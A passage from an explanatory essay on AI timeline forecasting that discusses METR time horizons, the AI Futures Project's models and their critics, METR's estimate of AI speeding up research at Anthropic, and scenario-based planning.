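All these dates depend on the human timings, and METR treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, redid the analysis with uncertainty in the task lengths included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The factor of 2.3 in the calculation above also comes from this check. It is the effect of a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times.

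The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. A ten percent difference in a 3.6-month doubling time is about 11 days, or two months over 5.6 doublings. This check strengthens the case for forecasting, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, the horizons of the newest models would be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

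METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty changes with length from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty does rise by nearly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

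The new fit predicted results better than the old one on tasks excluded from the fitting. It substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. So the reanalysis mainly revises estimates for GPT-4-era models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. A separate analysis, *BRIDGE* (2026), had fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and found that human time accounted for 81 percent of the variation in difficulty. The two results are compatible, since a straight line can fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

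For forecasters, the flat stretch matters more as a precedent. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that it could turn flat or steep again. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, the horizon will jump from one to the other and the June 2027 date in the table is too late. If year-long tasks need something that week-long tasks don't, the July 2028 date is too early. The extrapolation to 2,000 hours depends on task lengths that the January suite did not reach.

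The shape of the growth over time is similarly uncertain. In 2025 METR found that an exponential trend fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. It also rejected a trend that levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable statistical models fit the data from the January suite about equally well but give very different forecasts. The choice of curve matters little for forecasting the next doubling or two, but it matters a great deal for forecasting nine doublings ahead.

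### Tasks that need judgment

Unlike METR's tasks, much of the work that matters for advanced AI can't be checked by a program. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. The measure doesn't work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time people needed for a task was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

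The November suite included tasks meant to test judgment in AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did.

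The models are improving at this work too. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Forecasters cannot calculate a doubling time from grades like these. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November results, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

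Forecasters can fairly reply that a gap between checkable tasks and real work may only delay the date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR scale with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their models perform in the companies' own work. At 80 percent success, the horizons implied by the METR trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work improves at the same rate as METR's tasks, it runs about 18 months behind. With that delay, AI would still reach the year-long task around January 2030.

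Naam also disputes the assumption about the rate. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend would predict. If so, the gap widens every month and no fixed delay can correct for it. But four months is a short period, and Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from ECI scores because METR had not measured all of the models. Critics also object that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal horizons look too short. Still, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

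How much this matters depends on the milestone. If the milestone is a model that completes a year-long programming project with a clear specification and automatic tests, METR's trend measures nearly the right thing, and the dates in the table are a reasonable starting point. But an Automated Coder that replaced a company's engineers would also need their judgment about what is worth building and when a passing test means nothing. A forecaster who dates the Automated Coder from time horizons has to assume that AI will acquire this judgment about as fast as it has learned to finish longer tasks, and METR does not yet have a trend line that could confirm this.

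## Models that turn trends into arrival dates

A line drawn through past time horizons gives one date for each combination of task length and doubling time, while a timeline model gives a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster chooses a requirement for the milestone, usually an amount of effective compute, and projects how fast effective compute will grow. Many of these numbers are uncertain, so the forecaster gives each uncertain number a range. A computer draws a value from every range, finds the date when the projection meets the requirement, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone before 2029, the model gives a 30 percent chance of arrival before 2029.

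That 30 percent summarises the forecaster's inputs. Knight's champagne maker had counted real burst bottles, but the 10,000 runs are simulated, and a million more would make the figure more precise without adding any evidence. Whether a planner can treat the result as a Level 2 distribution depends on how well the ranges are justified and whether the model has the right structure.

The method also produces long tails of late dates. Companies cannot multiply their compute every year forever, so forecasters usually assume slower growth from about 2030. A run that has not met its requirement by then may take decades longer to do so.

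### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used several possible amounts based on biology, called anchors. The lowest started from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted the anchors and got a median arrival date of around 2050. Weighting rival models turns the many plausible models of Level 4 into the single distribution of Level 2, but only for someone who trusts the weights.

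The growth Cotra assumed for inputs soon looked too slow. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, while Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was halving every eight months. Cotra also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, but the cost of frontier runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast to around 2040. The anchors are harder to test. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute of a human childhood without transforming the world, which, taken at face value, counts against the lowest anchor. No measurement has shown which of the others, if any, is the right comparison.

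### The 2025 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project based its requirement on what AI systems can do. The model it published with *AI 2027* extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to the length of task that a "superhuman coder" would need to complete. This milestone is slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. The project gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

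In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist who writes as titotal criticized this assumption in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The horizon reaches any length within 50 months, so the date depends largely on the curve's shape and hardly at all on the starting point or the requirement. The physicist found little evidence for that shape, showed that it fitted METR's past data poorly, and identified places where the code did not match the written description.

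Lifland replied that month, acknowledged several of the errors and corrected the model, but defended the idea of superexponential growth, arguing that an AI that can do every task a person can do, however long, has an unlimited time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The argument is sound, but it does not establish when the trend starts to bend or how sharply. The two also disagreed about what to do with a weak model. titotal wanted plans that would hold up under great uncertainty. Lifland answered that such plans may not exist, and that ignoring short timelines is also a bet.

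### Three ways to set the requirement

The group's newer AI Futures Model simulates AI development as a loop. Human researchers, AI systems and compute produce better software. This raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and so speeds up the research. The model also needs a value for the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, and since August 2026 it has had three ways to set it.

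The oldest method uses the time horizon. The forecaster judges how long a task the Automated Coder must be able to do, and the model finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches that length. In the spring Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At his doubling time of 4 months, this change brings the milestone about 6 months closer. The problem that titotal identified also remains. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that the parameter for superexponential growth could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August Lifland and colleagues conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

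The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the level the forecaster guesses it will have reached when the company first has an Automated Coder. Suppose that level is 100 times today's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so a hundredfold increase corresponds to 30 points, or two years at the 15 points a year that the model assumes. The authors expect revenue growth to slow, however, and their median for the current rate is 5- to 7-fold a year. At sixfold a year, the hundredfold increase takes about 2.6 years. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI ability, for example if a company moves chips from research to serving customers.

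The authors give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon, but it is much clearer what level of uplift corresponds to the milestone. If a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, the AI must be multiplying their output many times over.

Each author sets the parameters and the weights for the three methods, and then adjusts the combined result by hand. The August forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

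| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other, so the forecasters disagreed mainly about how long the milestone might take if it did not come very soon.

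### Working the uplift method

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the authors track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially:

months to arrival = d × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

where d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians in August were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

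Estimates of present uplift vary widely. METR's trial with software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the true figure was probably higher. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses about 1.75 times for research engineering. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 times in an April survey.

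The highest figure comes from a July note in which METR (2026) worked backwards from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors produce. METR relates the two by

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

where M is the rise in code output, g is coding uplift, U is the speed-up of research as a whole, and σ measures how easily code can stand in for other research work. If σ is 1, the equation reduces to g = M, so coding uplift is 8. This treats the additional code as equally useful.

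The next table starts in mid-August 2026 and keeps the requirement at 20. Its last column uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from the staff surveys.

| Uplift now | Doublings needed | Arrival if d = 5 months | Arrival if d = 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | about May 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
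| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 8 | 1.4 | March 2027 | January 2027 |

Lowering present uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays the milestone by a year, and shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months brings it six months closer. The requirement matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median uplift at the milestone, adds only three and a half months. This is an advantage over the time horizon method, where uncertainty about whether the milestone needs month-long or ten-year tasks spans 6.9 doublings. But the table's range for present uplift, from 1.04 to 8, spans 7.5 doublings, so the uplift method mostly replaces uncertainty about the future requirement with uncertainty about the present. Better measurement could reduce uncertainty about present uplift, though, while nobody can measure today how long a task the Automated Coder will need to handle.

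The doubling time also depends on what employees report. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every 2 months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model employees were using in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. This doesn't affect the doubling time if they always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, but if they overstate it more as the tools improve and their enthusiasm grows, the true doubling time is longer.

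The median of Kokotajlo's full forecast was six months earlier than the date the simple formula gives. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches the milestone, partly because AI speeds up AI research.

### What agreement between the methods is worth

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and took the match as some reason for more confidence. The match would be a good reason if the methods were independent, since separate errors in each would be unlikely to lead to such similar dates.

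The three methods are only partly independent. They set the requirement differently but use the same projection of effective compute, and estimates of software progress alone range from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. If the shared projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. The evidence also overlaps. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's coding tool was already earning $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. A jump in coding ability would therefore raise time horizons, uplift and revenue together.

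The same people also chose the parameters for every method. In August they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters. So the match makes a gross error in any one requirement less likely, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model is right. It also doesn't settle the disagreement among the forecasters, since Lifland had the same three methods and reached a median more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

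### Adjustments for what the model leaves out

Neither Kokotajlo nor Halstead trusted the model enough to publish its output unchanged. Kokotajlo made only small changes, moving the date one month earlier and narrowing the distribution slightly. Halstead's version gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent. One worry was that AI might become very capable at narrow technical work while remaining too unreliable or poorly aligned for a company to do without engineers.

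Lifland moved the date later because training data may hold progress back more than the model assumes, and because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes. Experience supported the second reason. The 2025 model had put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but by August 2026 Lifland thought his own earlier forecast of 2030 looked closer to the truth.

Such adjustments are sensible, but no formula produces them. Readers can test how the model responds to a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5, but they have no way to check whether to add six months or six years for unknown problems. The Level 2 description of a trusted distribution therefore fits Kokotajlo's forecast better than Lifland's. More data may not bring the two forecasts together soon. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expected another year of evidence to narrow the forecast on average, but that the evidence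 could also widen it. This could happen if the milestone seems to be receding, because more of the probability then falls in later years, when compute and research staff grow more slowly and each step takes longer.

The forecasts are also of limited use to planners because they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until August 2026 the group had not been clear about this assumption. Its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming that there would be none. A planner who wants to predict the actual date has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown separately. Suppose a planner accepts Lifland's 50 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but sees a 30 percent chance that governments or companies will delay it past that date. The planner's own probability is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35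 percent. The 30 percent is a judgment about politics and can't be derived from compute trends or coding uplift.

### The November revision

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index that combines many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a 1.7-fold speed-up, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate.

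Both parts of that calculation are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. With an acceleration of 1.4 and the same 80 percent, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues responded five days later with forecasts for a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist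 before 2028.

Lifland's forecast changed the most. A Superhuman AI Researcher must be able to do all of a project's coding, so if one probably arrives in 2027, an Automated Coder probably arrives by then too. Lifland had therefore moved the median for the Automated Coder at least two years earlier in under three months, based on one report and a few other pieces of evidence.

The group used several methods, which gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

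| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

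The authors got the February date by keeping the model's ranges but discarding every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. This is the right way to use new evidence if the model's structure is sound. But the remaining runs were unlikely under the August model, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, and if the structure is wrong, they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly than it does in most runs that match November alone.

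In the median case among the filtered runs, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Research taste means judgment about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. In preliminary results that Halstead cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But on METR's more open-ended tasks, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The evidence does not yet justify much confidence in the February date.

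Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers experimental compute as another possible explanation for the speed-up. Researchers use this compute to test ideas before a large training run. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if the amount AI helps stayed the same.

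Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as the speed-up would require. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. About 7 times would explain a 1.6-fold speed-up in overall progress, but by Tadepalli's calculation, a company whose researchers were 7 times as fast would rather lose 98 percent of them than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into researchers working 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

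The survey is a strong reason to distrust the polls, although it measures another company's staff and compares the newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. The point about experimental compute is more serious for the November forecasts, because it applies directly to METR's 80 percent. Outsiders cannot resolve it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and 凤凰网 lists key research inputs among the missing figures. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had access to that evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it.

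Some readers accepted the direction of the revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model, published in February 2026, tests how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity is necessary. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, makes no use of time horizons, and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It dates a different milestone, the automation of 99 percent of AI research and development. Two equations do most of the work:

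rate of software progress = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

L is human research labour, C is compute, and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f. People do only the remaining tasks, so if half are automated, they can put twice as much labour into each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further software improvements get harder. In the second equation, σ is the usual S-shaped curve, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises after that.

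Much of the uncertainty lies in the parameter v. Kwa lets 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2. To take automation from 50 to 99 percent, effective compute must grow about 1,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5 and about 240 million-fold if it is 4.2. Kwa has software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold at the start of 2026, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the first case would take 2.7 years and the second 7.5. In the model the rate changes, since automation speeds up research while diminishing returns and slower compute growth hold progress back.

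With every parameter drawn at random from its range, the median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research and that capabilities do not grow superexponentially, so the later date is no surprise. The result suggests that the case for powerful AI in the 2030s does not depend on the disputed curve in the AI Futures Model. Kwa also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

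The result is weaker support than a fully independent forecast would be, because Kwa based the model on the AI Futures Model and took the parameter ranges from other timeline models and from asking around. The two models could therefore share mistakes. Testing the model against past data would help, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely to be feasible. The main effect in the model is AI speeding up AI research, and there was hardly any of that to measure before 2025.

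## The case for scenarios or for planning without probabilities

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both turn uncertain inputs into a single probability distribution, and nobody can test either one against a past arrival of advanced AI. Many planners conclude that they should not rely on such a distribution. Those who take the Level 3 position would still list the futures worth preparing for, while those who take the Level 4 position doubt the list, or the models behind it, and would rather keep the ability to change course.

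Official documents sometimes cite Level 4 uncertainty as the reason to use scenarios, then offer a Level 3 list of possible futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, recommends scenarios for cases in which "even the range of possibilities" is unknown, and then describes five futures.

### Four premises

The argument for leaving out probabilities runs as follows:

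1. To date a milestone, a forecaster needs a model that connects measurable trends to it, and researchers have not agreed on one.
2. The milestone has no precedent, and no forecast of its arrival has come due, so nobody can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good.
3. The people who must decide together do not share a probability distribution.
4. Forecasts affect investment and policy, and so change the date that forecasters are trying to predict.

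Planners should therefore compare policies across several futures, or build in ways to change course, instead of choosing the policy with the best expected result.

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement about models to three questions: whether present methods will reach AGI if companies keep scaling them up, how quickly very capable AI would change the economy, and how much AI will speed up AI research. The disagreement has little to do with the data. Someone who thinks present methods are enough can read the compute trend as pointing to AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while someone who thinks AGI needs an entirely new approach can accept every figure in that trend and still expect AGI in the 2050s or later. On the economy, those who expect slow change point out that American manufacturing took two to four decades to become more productive after it first adopted electricity, while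 those who expect fast change point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

A few rival models would lead only to Level 3, because a planner could write one scenario for each. But Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the field is in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers do not yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, the right model may be one that nobody has written, and more data would not settle the dispute. This supports the Level 4 position, though mainly for broad milestones such as AGI. For the next doubling of METR's time horizon, researchers mostly agree on what would count as evidence.

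The lack of a precedent matters because forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI governance, argues that nobody can calculate one for the transition to transformative AI because humanity has never been through one. A good record on other questions may not help either, since a forecaster who is reliable about next year's test scores can still be unreliable about AGI. But this is a reason to build a record rather than give up on probabilities. Sarma and colleagues themselves want forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would gradually show whose judgment deserves more weight.

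Even with good models and long records, a committee would have to agree on whose probabilities to use, and discussion may not settle that. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters debated the risk from AI for months without converging. But a committee that can't agree on probabilities can still use Level 3 methods if its members can agree on a short list of futures.

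### How forecasts change what they predict

Moore's law is the best-known example. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat the trend as a schedule, because a firm that fell behind it would lose to its rivals. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association used the trend as the baseline for a technology roadmap, which helped firms, investors and governments plan together. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that once such a trend is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

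AI forecasts may also affect what they predict. A forecast that AI will arrive early attracts money and talent, which brings its arrival closer. But the forecast may also alarm governments into making rules that delay it. Forecasters who cannot tell which response will be stronger do not know whether their own forecast will hasten or delay AI's arrival.

This does not always make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if a government leaves it alone, and a 20 percent chance if the government regulates it. Suppose also that the government pays attention to a published forecast p, and that its chance of regulating is equal to p. The true probability of arrival is then

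0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.8 − 0.6p

A forecaster who publishes 50 percent will be right, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose that the government regulates if the published figure is above 50 percent and not otherwise. Any forecast above 50 percent then makes the true probability 20 percent, and any other forecast makes it 80 percent, so no published forecast can be right.

Real governments are less mechanical, so the premise does not rule out probabilities. But it does mean that forecasters must model both AI progress and how people will respond. The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, but its forecasts could still encourage investment. Investment also provides less independent evidence about timelines than it seems to. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most are often the ones that predict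 AGI soonest, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other.

### Lists of futures

In February 2026 the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and revised their drafts with a larger expert group. They also extended measured trends to make each scenario concrete. The table gives their figures for software, using METR's 50% time horizon.

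| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law |
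| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10 percent faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each scenario and assign no probabilities. This helps when an assumption is disputed. Their Progress Accelerates scenario, for example, uses nearly the same curve that titotal attacked in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model. A scenario writer only has to show that the curve is plausible and doesn't have to decide, as a forecaster does, how much weight it deserves.

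The experts all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, but they expected AI in 2030 to perform at about the level of the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenarios. They could rank the futures by likelihood without assigning probabilities, which is the ranked level in Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's scale of uncertainty.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of research on AI risks, includes the same four scenarios and calls all of them plausible. This is not independent support, because Hobbs and colleagues had drawn on discussions with the report's writing team, and Yoshua Bengio, the report's first-named author, was one of the nine experts they interviewed.

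The scenarios dated quickly. In Progress Stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 have a software horizon of four hours. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's measurements had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published its paper. By November they had reached about a work week. The two-day horizon in Progress Slows is also out of date if a day means eight hours of work, and nearly so if it means 24. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a plateau that begins after 2027. But a forecaster had good reason to doubt the four-hour figure from the start, because even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's level in August 2025 to more than four hours by early 2026. Probabilities, which scenario writers leave out, can therefore be useful for near-term trends.

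Scenario writers can also start from open questions and combine the possible answers, a method called morphological analysis. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The office eliminated the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope. AI progress slows in two of its five futures, so a forecast of AI capability could not be used to distinguish them. In one, few people adopt AI and it causes little disruption, while in the other adoption is much wider and many people lose their jobs.

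In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, present five scenarios from a larger exercise of this kind. The team cut 25 candidate factors to nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with outside experts. The final five range from a plateau to a rapid take-off. The team considered giving likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions that lead to it.

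Combining timelines with other factors in a scenario is worth the effort because it can reverse a judgment about which timeline is better. In an example from Convergence Analysis, AGI in 20 years may seem preferable to AGI in five when timelines are considered alone. But if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, its benefits might make the earlier date better.

Someone who holds the Level 4 position can point to outcomes that such lists miss. The Centre for Future Generations gave each of its five scenarios a growth rate for the largest training run, from 2.5 times a year in the plateau to 3.5 times in the take-off. It started from about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so even the slowest growth gives about 1.2 × 10²⁷ for 2025. But in mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was about 5 × 10²⁶. A company may have kept a larger run secret. If not, all five scenarios were too high within a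 year. The Centre advises readers to compare the scenarios rather than rely on single figures, but comparing them would not reveal an error they all share.

The lists also share contributors. Hobbs and Docherty gave feedback on the Centre's scenarios, and so did Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ho. A mistaken assumption could therefore end up in several lists and in the forecasts.

### RAND's signal ratings

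Planners who trust neither a date nor a list can still ask which evidence to rely on. Sarma and colleagues rated six signals that people often cite in discussions of timelines:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are a biased sample |
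| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if designs or training methods change |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date, so a planner can trust the compute trend and still have no idea when AGI will arrive. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is harder to accept. It is based on agreement among surveys, prediction markets and compute models, but Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

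The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND report from the researchers' outlines. The researchers checked and revised the drafts, and found invented citations and outdated facts in them. They saw no sign that the errors were biased in one direction, but remained alert to blind spots that the models might share. At least one inconsistency remains in the report, where one chapter gives Gemini 3 Deep Think a score of roughly 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, while a table in the next chapter lists leading models as well below expert level on it. The report reviews published work and adds no new data, so its ratings are best read as the researchers' judgment.

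### Planning by events instead of dates

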